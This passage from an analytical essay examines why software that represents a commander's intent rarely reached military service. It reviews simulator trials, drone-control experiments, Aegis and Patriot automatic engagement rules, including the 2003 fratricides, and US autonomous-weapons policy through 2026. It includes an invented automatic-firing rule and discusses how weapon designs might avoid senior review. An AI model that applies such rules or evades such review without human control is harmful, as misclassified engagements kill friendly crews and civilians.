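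In February and March 1998, four two-person crews flew the system in Boeing's simulator. Miller reports that each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator. Each crew then flew fourteen short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half of each with the associate and half without. People played the headquarters, the artillery and the wingmen, and sent the crews mission changes in flight. The aircraft had the same advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment in both conditions, so the comparison was a fair test of the associate software as a whole.

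This experiment was a much narrower test of intent estimation, which worked only for "Actions on Contact", the drill for meeting an unexpected enemy. The pilots rated how often the software activated the drill, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The average was 4.15, slightly above "frequently", for activating it when it should have, and 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for activating it when they meant to continue past the threat.

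These ratings don't give an error rate. Suppose a crew needs the drill four times in a mission and deliberately flies past a threat sixteen times. If the software activates the drill three of the four times it is needed and four of the sixteen times it is not, the pilots could fairly describe it as frequently right and seldom wrong, even though four of its seven activations would be false alarms.

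The false alarms tended to come during deliberate attacks, and Miller lists better discrimination in that situation among the improvements needed before the flight demonstrations. A crew that is attacking on purpose presumably manoeuvres, aims its weapons and uses the radio much as a surprised crew does, and the software could detect only this behaviour, not the purpose behind it.

Mistakes did little harm, because the crew could see and correct the inferred task on the lighted buttons. Pilots complained that they had not had enough training with them, but still gave them average usefulness ratings of 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. Four text labels were a simple remedy for imperfect inference, although they require someone with a moment to look at them.

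With the associate, workload fell from 57 to 46 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Based on the published statistics, the true reduction was plausibly between about 3 and 19 points. The largest drop was in time pressure, from 62 to 46. But the associate also planned routes and managed the displays, and nobody measured how much of the improvement came from estimating intent, so an associate that didn't estimate intent might have done almost as well.

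It is less clear whether the crews also fought better. Pilots rated themselves about half a point more effective on a five-point scale when they flew with the associate, but the workload questionnaire's item on performance showed no significant difference. Miller suggests that the pilots may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the equipment they had. Objective measures such as detections and losses could have settled the question, but the team was still analysing them when the paper appeared.

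All eight pilots left every display aid on, although they could have turned any of them off before or during their full missions. This is better evidence than a questionnaire. But if 30% of pilots would normally turn something off, a group of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. The pilots also knew they were there to evaluate the system, which gave them a reason to leave it on.

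A crew can leave an aid on without checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Helicopter crews in combat work under those conditions, so some of the reduction in workload may have come from checking less, which would be harmless on most flights and dangerous on a few.

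The pilots also rated the software as almost always predictable, which Miller thinks may have helped them tolerate its mistakes. Predictability is easier in a system with a fixed set of tasks and displays. A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks describes a newer problem with autonomous agents, whose behaviour can be correct but unexpected. Aircrews have traditionally treated surprising behaviour as a malfunction, so they might accept a more capable associate less readily than the pilots accepted the 1998 one.

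### Calling a play

Alternatively, the operator can tell the software what they want, in a form short enough to use under pressure. Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed this idea under the name Playbook. When a coach calls a play, the players already know its goal and may adapt their movements within its limits, so the coach does not direct each step. Similarly, an operator picks a play such as "watch this building", and the software plans the routes and camera angles.

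A play is a modest formal representation of intent. Designers encode the goal and the acceptable methods beforehand, so the operator has little to enter during a mission. In Cycorp's evaluation, by contrast, military experts took days to describe two courses of action. However, a play usually omits the reason for the goal, such as why a particular building matters.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two equal teams of robots. In the first, plays (prepared behaviours) made operators more successful and faster when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. This is encouraging because one would expect prepared behaviours to do badly against an unpredictable opponent.

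In the second experiment, operators did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. The flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight. This may be because choosing among several ways to give an order takes attention, but the plays themselves may also have been less suited to larger teams.

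*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment with a more military task. The participants were six pairs of young men who played video games at least ten hours a week and had no military experience. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones, with one partner watching a city building and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, fire on any that acquired a gun, and answer chat messages.

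The pairs worked in three ways: by manual control, with plays, and with camera tools that did not fly the aircraft. The three plays were for watching a point, patrolling a route, and preparing to fire. A composite score weighted the tasks by priority.

| Measure | Manual | Plays | Camera tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 61.6% | 66.2% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy in firing on armed vehicles | 56.2% | 60.4% | 32.3% |
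| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58.3% | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| Usefulness, as rated by users (out of 7) | – | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Fern and colleagues conclude that the plays improved overall performance, but the difference in composite score between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. The plays clearly helped with particular tasks. Operators using them marked civilian vehicles more accurately, and in the city they took about 33 seconds to fire on an armed vehicle instead of 65. Operators reported similar workloads in all three conditions.

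In the study in the table's last row, users rated the camera tools as near-perfect in usefulness, the same as the plays, although they scored fourteen percentage points lower with the tools than with no aid. The users were twelve gamers with a few practice runs, and trained pilots may judge their equipment better. But the result shows that enthusiastic ratings can accompany worse performance, so the 1998 ratings from the helicopter trial can't replace the missing objective data.

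### When no play fits

Plays should help in the situations they were designed for. The harder case is what Miller, Parasuraman and their colleagues called a "non-optimal play environment", where no play exists for what the operator needs or the available ones fit badly. They suggested that operators might then trust a poorly fitting play too much, expect the software to deal with the problem, or be out of practice at manual control. If so, plays could leave operators worse off in a novel situation than if they had never had them.

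Tyler Shaw, Miller, Parasuraman and others tested this in an experiment reported in 2010. Operators controlled three simulated drones with different levels of automation, and at one point faced an unexpected event that did not suit the higher-level plays and required manual control. Operators who had the highest-level plays and could also revert to manual control responded fastest, so access to plays evidently had not dulled their reactions. One surprise in a short session is a mild test, though, because skills fade over months and people usually become complacent after a long run of good performance.

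The chat messages in the drone experiment offer a less direct test, since none of the three plays covered them. Operators answered about ten percentage points fewer messages with plays than under manual control, but the share fell just as far with the camera tools. The drop may therefore come from having any extra controls to manage, rather than from plays drawing attention away from tasks they didn't cover. When operators did answer, they answered more quickly with plays.

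In both experiments a person had to notice that the plays did not cover the problem. The software therefore did not have to recognise for itself when its assumptions had failed, as software acting on an encoded purpose must, but somebody had to keep watch. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expected that soldiers supervising the Army's future robots would sometimes need to intervene by hand. That is practical with a few robots, but an operator supervising eight has less attention for each.

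### Accepting help and giving up authority

These results are further evidence against the idea that users disliked this kind of software and refused to work with it, but the samples are too small to rule out a minority of determined sceptics.

The experiments barely tested reluctance to delegate. The helicopter software that the crews flew with rearranged their displays. Its designers had also planned to let pilots decide in advance whether the software could send a report to headquarters on its own or only after the copilot approved it. That choice would have been an excellent measure of willingness to delegate, but it was part of the task-allocation function, which the team left out of the simulation. In the drone experiment, the play for attacking a vehicle prepared the laser and the missile, but the operator still had to fire. RoboFlag's operators let robots attack and defend without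 detailed supervision, but only a game was at stake. None of the participants would have had to answer for a dead civilian or a lost company, as a commander might.

The evidence on brittleness is also mixed. The helicopter software estimated intent for only one task, so there was no way to tell how well it coped outside its repertoire. Its known weakness was mistaking a deliberate attack for a reaction to the enemy, which is a confusion between two familiar activities rather than a failure to handle an unfamiliar one.

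The officers in Shattuck's study showed something very like brittleness when they stuck to their assigned mission after events had made it obsolete. Armies still give such officers companies to command, and rely on training, supervision and the radio to limit the damage. Brittleness therefore explains the absence of software that acts alone on a commander's purpose better than it explains the absence of associate software that works beside a crew.

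## Systems in service: the narrow forms of intent that were fielded

Armed forces have fielded some software that acts on a commander's instructions without waiting for further orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx gun among the air-defence systems that can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. All three have been in service for decades. Unlike these weapons, Command Post of the Future is an Army planning system, which automated staff procedures in Iraq and Afghanistan. These examples show that the obstacles that stopped the cockpit associates do not keep every such system out of service.

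### Aegis: conditions a captain sets in advance

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons. The US Navy first fielded it in 1983, and more than eighty of its ships carried it by the time Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) described how crews use it. Its Command and Decision computer follows "doctrine statements", which are short programs rather than the written principles for officers that "doctrine" usually means. Each consists of conditions that the captain has approved beforehand and the computer's response when an object on the radar meets them.

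The captain also chooses how much of the response is automatic:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the radar track | Targets it and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Completes more of the process | Must still act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Can stop the engagement |

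One ship can mix these settings, for instance by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The sailors who work with Aegis start writing doctrine statements months before a ship deploys, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves the result. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf may therefore carry different statements from one in the western Pacific. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the statements with the weapons electrically disabled, to check that ordinary local traffic does not trigger the statements. Only the captain may activate a statement, unless the captain has given that authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

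### One rule, line by line

The Navy does not publish its doctrine statements, but some of the ingredients are public. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory about linking ships' radars, describes doctrine for identifying targets. It uses speed, position relative to borders and airways, and replies to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio challenge that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An invented rule for firing could use similar conditions:

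```
For any radar track:
  IF    it is closing on this ship
  AND   its speed is above V
  AND   its height is below H
  AND   it is outside every civil airway
  AND   it has not answered the IFF challenge
  THEN  fire, unless an operator stops the engagement
```

A cruise missile skimming the waves meets all five conditions. An airliner that has just taken off may be low, fast and heading for the ship, but it is on an airway and its transponder replies, so the computer does nothing. A friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder is a harder case, because it may meet every condition. The crew could raise V to spare the fighter, but slower missiles would then get through. They could instead exempt a corridor for returning aircraft, but an enemy missile flying down the corridor would not trigger the rule either.

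The rule does not record why the ship is there. If the ship is escorting a tanker, a missile heading for the tanker may fail the first condition, and the computer will hold fire when the captain would want it to shoot. The crew can write another rule for the tanker, but only if someone thinks of it in time. Scharre calls doctrine the embodiment of the captain's intent, which is fair if intent means only when to shoot. In Klein's terms, however, the rules contain constraints and key decisions made early, but not the purpose of the mission.

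Captains accept the risk of automatic fire because people may be too slow. In a simulation that Scharre watched, a trained crew took well under a minute to fire manually at a single target, and Semi-Auto cut this time by more than half. Missiles that appear 25 kilometres away and fly at 300 metres per second would arrive in about 83 seconds. A crew that needs 30 seconds per shot and works on one target at a time would still be preparing its third shot. The watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters and shooting at patrol boats.

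Even so, captains delegate sparingly. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as he had it tested and ready. During the Auto-Special demonstration, an officer turned a key to allow firing and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. The crew then repeated the shot and destroyed the missile in flight. Reluctance to delegate led the Navy to add switches and written permissions rather than reject the system.

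In the worst accident involving Aegis, in 1988, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter while fighting Iranian boats, and the captain ordered the shot that killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on its normal route with its transponder working, so Scharre argues that Aegis would not have fired under well-written doctrine. He is probably right, but a rule against firing automatically does not prevent a captain from ordering a shot.

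Scharre also wrote that there had been no similar incident in the nearly thirty years since. That record ended in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The U.S. Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser. These findings concern people more than doctrine statements, but they suggest that the discipline Scharre admired is hard to maintain.

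### Patriot: rules that failed in service

Patriot, the US Army's main air- and missile-defence system, is a better test of preset rules because its crews relied on them more heavily. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s, gives its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles designed to fight at the edge of space in an all-out war. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles are too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to trust the mode too much.

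On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the aircraft descended, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air.

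The crew followed the rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had under ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The Army reacted by adding a human check, which contributed to the next accident. According to Hawley, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but left the computers in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but because the computers were in automatic mode, a launcher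 fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

This was literally a failure to convey intent. The officer's words had an effect on the machine that he did not intend, because of a setting he had forgotten or did not know about. A one-line back-brief from the software, such as "ready means fire", might have saved the pilot.

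A rule can be right about almost all friendly aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires, as figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, show. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken engagements amounted to one per 20,500 sorties, but 18% of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units. The Board noted that friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and that crews had trained for a largely automatic way of operating that would suit a heavy missile attack.

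Some of these errors were foreseeable. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that crews did not learn about it in training. He had an interest in this conclusion, since the Army had ignored his 1992 paper on the dangers of automation. But the Board and the British inquiry both independently criticised the training of crews to trust the system, which supports his main point.

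After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. The Army changed the software and tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, somewhat like the one on an Aegis ship. Hawley reported that similar mistaken engagements still occurred all too often when the Army tested these changes, though he also thought the test unit was too poorly trained for a fair trial. A decade later, he wrote that trainees now learned to question the computer's classifications, but that training was not much longer and similar errors still appeared in tests, particularly when events did not go as expected.

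Patriot's trouble with unexpected events is consistent with brittleness being a serious obstacle to fielding, but the Army kept the system. An army will accept brittle rules if the alternative is being hit by ballistic missiles, and Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth.

### Command Post of the Future: procedures learned from one demonstration

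Command Post of the Future was a set of live maps, tables and charts on which staff in different headquarters could work together. It did not choose targets, nor did it try to predict a battle as Deep Green was meant to. It began as a DARPA project, and the Army started deploying it in 2004. Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, who worked on the addition described here, reported in *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (2012) that it was by then standard equipment for nearly every Army unit.

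The software was flexible but tedious to use. After an event such as the loss of an aircraft, a soldier would build a "storyboard" with a map, the key facts and recommended actions. Laying out the blank storyboard alone could take many minutes. Myers and colleagues therefore added software from another DARPA programme, Personalized Assistant that Learns, which could turn one demonstration of a task into a reusable procedure.

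The software first records the user's actions as recognisable steps, such as centring a map on an event. It then replaces the particular event with a variable so the procedure works for other events. If the user has repeated the same steps for each item in a list, it can create a loop. It can also infer where information came from, so if the user types a message containing details from an incident report, the procedure can copy the corresponding fields from the next report. Several generalisations may fit a single demonstration, and the software chooses between them using fixed preferences, such as one for shorter procedures. More examples would have narrowed the choice, but users were generally unwilling to give them.

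Rules could start a procedure at a set time, when data changed, or when something changed in a marked area of the map. In outline, one might look like this:

```
WHEN  someone records an event of type "downed aircraft"
DO    create a storyboard for that event
      centre its map on the event's location
      notify the listed staff
```

This has the same structure as the Aegis rule, with a condition and a response, but a mistake normally costs only somebody's time.

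In May 2010 the Army assessed the addition at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, during a brigade-style final exam before deployment.

 

The unit was on a routine three-week rotation and was free to use or ignore the new functions. It had helped build the library of procedures it was given. The Army then sent questionnaires to members of the unit and to the experienced observers who oversaw the exercise. It concluded that the software had significantly improved the unit's work with the system, in some situations reducing hours of work to minutes, without slowing the system down. On that basis, the Army decided to deploy the software.

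The test was more realistic because soldiers chose what to use and were not there mainly to evaluate the software. But the Army had no comparison group, and a unit that has spent months helping to design a library is likely to think well of it. The assessment is good evidence that soldiers found the software useful, but weaker evidence of how much time it saved.

The Army also wanted it quickly, so the developers, who had planned for about two years of work, had to deliver a robust version in about nine months. In late summer 2010 a team began upgrading installations, first in Iraq and then in Afghanistan, and spent two to five weeks at each one. The functions were used in real operations, and the Army was building them into its main version of the system. Myers and colleagues wrote only two years later, so we cannot tell from their account whether the addition stayed in use after the people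 who championed it left. On the maturity scale, it had passed limited deployment and was entering regular service.

### What the Army restricted and what soldiers ignored

In the first deployment, most soldiers could run procedures from a library, but only a small team of trained library builders, drawn from field support and training staff, could teach the software new procedures or change existing ones. Myers and colleagues call this a difficult decision, because learning from demonstration was meant to let ordinary users automate their own work. They feared that a badly taught procedure could damage important data or disrupt the system. Soldiers also changed jobs so often that few understood the software well enough to foresee what a procedure would do. The developers were working on safeguards and an editor that would let them open the learning function to everyone.

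The restriction moved the encoding work but did not eliminate it. Units still benefited greatly, because library builders could often make a requested change in days or weeks, while the normal software release cycle took eighteen months.

Moving procedures between units was harder than the developers expected. Each group of units had its own database, and a procedure taught in one referred to that database's tables, including the table of significant events. Somebody had to redirect each reference before another unit could use the procedure. For complex products, this required deep knowledge of the second unit's data and of what the original author had intended, so the developers relied on human experts. The software had recorded the author's steps but not the reasons for them, which made procedures harder to adapt when circumstances changed.

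Soldiers adopted the simplest automation most readily. The storyboard creator took a few clicks, and its product looked like the storyboards soldiers already made. One soldier could try it while colleagues waited to see whether it worked. Soldiers made much less use of a more powerful workflow for managing reports of significant events. It reflected the habits of the unit that had helped design it, and it was useful only if everyone involved in reporting switched at the same time. The developers later changed it so that soldiers could use parts of it separately.

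Even within one army, and with trainers on the spot, people were slow to adopt a tool whose benefits depended on everyone else adopting it too. The same problem held back the machine-readable orders language on a larger scale. Newly arrived units welcomed help with their procedures, but units about to go home saw little reason to take the risk of adopting it.

### Why these systems reached service

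| | Aegis doctrine statements | Patriot in 2003 | Command Post of the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | When to engage tracks near a ship | Classifying and engaging missiles and aircraft | Repetitive staff work on a computer |
| Time pressure | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to about a minute | Minutes to hours |
| Who writes the rules | The ship's crew, with the captain's approval | Designers, years earlier | Library builders, with the unit's advice |
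| Can a person override them? | Yes, with a firing key and an abort button | Yes, but with little time or information | Yes, usually with no urgency |

Time pressure gave the Navy and the Army a strong reason to delegate in air defence. Users of the planning software could have continued to build storyboards by hand, but delegation was easy to accept because mistakes did little harm. Commanders seem willing to let software act if people are too slow to do the job or if errors do little harm. Many uses of a formal commander's intent meet neither condition. For example, a brigade staff choosing a course of action usually has hours to think, and a bad choice can get many people killed.

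Local control over the rules probably made them safer. An Aegis crew can fit its conditions to the missiles it expects to meet, whereas the Patriot battery in Kuwait applied criteria for weapons from all over the world. Scharre argues that the automation contains the captain's intent in Aegis, and the designers' and testers' intent in Patriot. However, Aegis crews also practised more and had more experienced people in charge, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

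The ability to override a rule is less useful than it appears in the table. Patriot crews could legally and physically have stopped both engagements, but they lacked the information to know they should. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. In his experience, the requirement for "positive human control", which resembles the one in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, had little effect on how air-defence systems were built or used.

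All three systems encode conditions or procedures and leave purpose to people. An Aegis captain who receives a new mission activates different statements, and the computer needs no representation of the reason. A staff officer decides whether a storyboard will help the commander, and the software lays it out. The Pilot's Associate, by contrast, had to infer what a pilot was trying to achieve, and Deep Green would have had to infer what a commander meant by an arrow on a map. Both needed a correct account of the user's goals before they could help, which made their task much harder.

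Leaving out purpose was not enough to get a system fielded, though. The machine-readable orders language also dealt mostly with tasks, and it was used only in exercises. A single ship, battery or soldier could benefit from the fielded systems without waiting for partners, and those systems belonged to equipment that their service already had a budget to buy and maintain. Three cases are too few to show how much each advantage contributed.

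Patriot comes closest to a test of what happens when a narrow rule moves into a wider setting. Its automatic logic was designed for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the designers could tolerate a high risk of error, but the Army used it in crowded airspace where nearly everything was friendly. Nobody knows whether Safeguard would have worked in the war it was designed for. But Patriot's logic depended on people to supply what it left out, and on the night of 22 March the battery's crew lacked the radio links that might have told them a Tornado was returning to base.

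## Doctrine, directives and surveys: who may delegate what to a machine

Doctrine, the rules on delegation and what is known of soldiers' opinions give less support than one might expect to the idea that formal representations of intent rarely reached service because armed forces do not want machines to decide things. Some decisions do suggest this explanation. For example, after Patriot's fatal mistakes in 2003, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing on their own authority.

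### Responsibility, permission and distrust

If an officer sent a driverless truck to deliver ammunition to a forward platoon, a person would have to answer for whatever the truck did on the way, because a machine cannot be tried in court. This legal responsibility does not prevent delegation, since commanders delegate to lieutenants every day and also answer for much of what those lieutenants do.

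A policy limit is different because it may forbid the officer to send the truck or require permission from someone more senior. Even if the rules allow it, the officer may distrust the truck because it got stuck last week and send a human driver instead.

Distrust, accountability and policy limits have different remedies, though people often call all three reluctance to delegate. Better software may overcome an officer's distrust, but it will not change who is responsible, and a policy limit remains until someone rewrites the policy. An officer who insists that a human must always be accountable for the use of force may still be happy to use the truck.

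### Mission command with a machine as the subordinate

US Army doctrine bases mission command on seven principles. Hepworth and colleagues compare them with the lists of other armed forces, and add ratings, which they take from a 2020 work by Bunker, of whether a machine could satisfy each one:

| Principle | US Army | British Army | NATO | Could a machine satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | – | – | Yes |
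| Mutual trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes | Yes | – | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Yes | – | – | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes | – | – | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | – | – | Yes |

The British list also includes unity of command and freedom of action, and NATO's includes decentralised execution.

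Mutual trust appears in all three lists and is the only principle that machines fail outright. Hepworth and colleagues think a commander can have confidence in a machine but that the machine cannot return it. Human subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to stand by them after a reasonable decision goes wrong, but a program does not need that reassurance. Delegation depends on the commander's confidence in the subordinate, which in Australian doctrine rests on competence at the assigned task, and a machine can demonstrate that competence.

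The "yes" for risk acceptance, however, is too generous. Hepworth and colleagues argue that machines suit this principle because they can quantify risk and then choose a course of action. A program may well estimate that a route carries a 10% chance of detection, but somebody has to decide whether arriving twenty minutes earlier is worth that risk. Unless the commander has said whether it is, the program has nothing to compare the 10% with.

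None of the principles rules out a machine as a subordinate, but they were written for people, so they do not permit one either.

### What Directive 3000.09 restricts

The main American rule on letting machines use force is Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012 as the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither defines an appropriate level nor requires a person to approve every shot. The language in the international debate is similarly broad. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations' group of experts on such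 weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Such a weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before fielding. But many systems are exempt from this review, and others fall outside the directive altogether. Applied to the kinds of system that researchers designed around intent, or that armed forces fielded without it, the 2023 text works out roughly as follows:

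| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Headquarters planning software | Outside the directive, because it is not a weapon |
| Machine-readable orders for a simulator | Outside the directive, for the same reason |
| Unarmed supply or ambulance robot | Outside the directive, because it is unarmed |
| Cockpit associate, with the pilot choosing targets and firing | Semi-autonomous at most, so no senior review |
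| Crewed ship defending itself against missiles, with an operator supervising | Covered, but exempt from senior review |
| Armed robot that chooses its own targets to serve a commander's purpose | Covered, with senior review before development and before fielding |

Only the armed robot in the last row would face the full procedure. A formal statement of purpose would also matter most for that robot, so the directive could hinder the most ambitious use of formal intent, though it hardly hinders the others.

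The directive also makes intent a standard that weapons have to meet. A weapon must finish an engagement within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and if it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" partly in terms of the commander's intent. But neither version requires anyone to encode a purpose, so a commander can comply by drawing a box on a map and setting a time limit.

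The dates are even stronger evidence against the directive as an explanation. The Pilot's Associate ended in 1992, the helicopter associate gave its demonstration flights in 1999, and DARPA started Deep Green in 2008. A policy from 2012 cannot have stopped the first two and probably had little to do with the third.

Even after 2012, the review seems to have blocked very little. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any that did received a waiver, which the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need. Developers may also have avoided designs that would trigger the review, in which case the directive could have prevented some systems without any official refusing one. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because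 Pentagon officials do not discuss which weapons have been reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2023).

### The policy changes of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and requires AI systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. This comes close to requiring software that follows intent, although the order does not specify who should write down the objectives, or how.

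Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine combat veteran, warned that a hurried rewrite could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths and lead allies to withdraw access to their bases. The deadline passed on 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, news reports still cited the 2023 text as the rule, and as of early December no public replacement appears to exist.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the requirement for human judgement and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also require a means for operators to intervene and a record of the data and logic behind each choice of target. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

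On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the services' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo adds that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap drones quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention how commanders will tell the drones what to achieve. Still, the command could become a permanent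 buyer, which the older projects lacked.

According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The June order then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

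A customer that rejects a vendor's limits can still apply its own, so the Pentagon did not necessarily want unlimited delegation. But support for its own limits has been patchy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A congressional watchdog also found that AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). This is weak evidence about attitudes in the 1990s, but the Pentagon does not look like an institution that refuses on principle to hand decisions to software.

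### What cadets said and what staffs did

Opinion surveys should be the most direct evidence of professional distrust. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow compared US military cadets' willingness to deploy in "centaur" teams, where humans direct the robots, and "minotaur" teams, where the machine directs the humans. Hepworth and colleagues report that the cadets were more willing to deploy in centaur teams.

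The cadets preferred centaurs, in which a human directs the machine, to taking orders from a machine. A commander who gives a robot an objective and leaves the method to it is still directing it, so delegation through commander's intent belongs with the centaurs. The preference therefore need not reflect distrust of machines and is compatible with considerable willingness to delegate. It does not prove such willingness, since "directing" a robot could also mean steering it with a joystick. Hepworth and colleagues give neither the number of cadets nor the size of the difference, and cadets have not yet had to answer for a unit in combat.

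A better test of reluctance would describe a human subordinate and a program with the same record of mistakes, and ask experienced officers which decisions they would leave to each. If the officers gave the program less authority however good its record was, they would be reluctant to delegate to a machine because it is a machine. If they gave both the same authority, they would only be cautious about software that makes more mistakes than a person or whose record they do not know.

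Officers' use of a system can differ from the attitudes they report, because surveys ask what people would prefer, while a staff at war has to meet deadlines with the tools it has. Lacey (2026) says in *Humanity's Last Order* that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting system, made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about 342 a day or one every four minutes. This rate does not show how carefully anyone checked the software's suggestions, because the time available for each strike depends on how many teams shared the work. Working around the clock, twenty teams would each have had about 84 minutes per strike, but five would have had only 21. Heavy use does not prove trust either, because officers may use a system they doubt if the alternative is too slow or their superiors insist.

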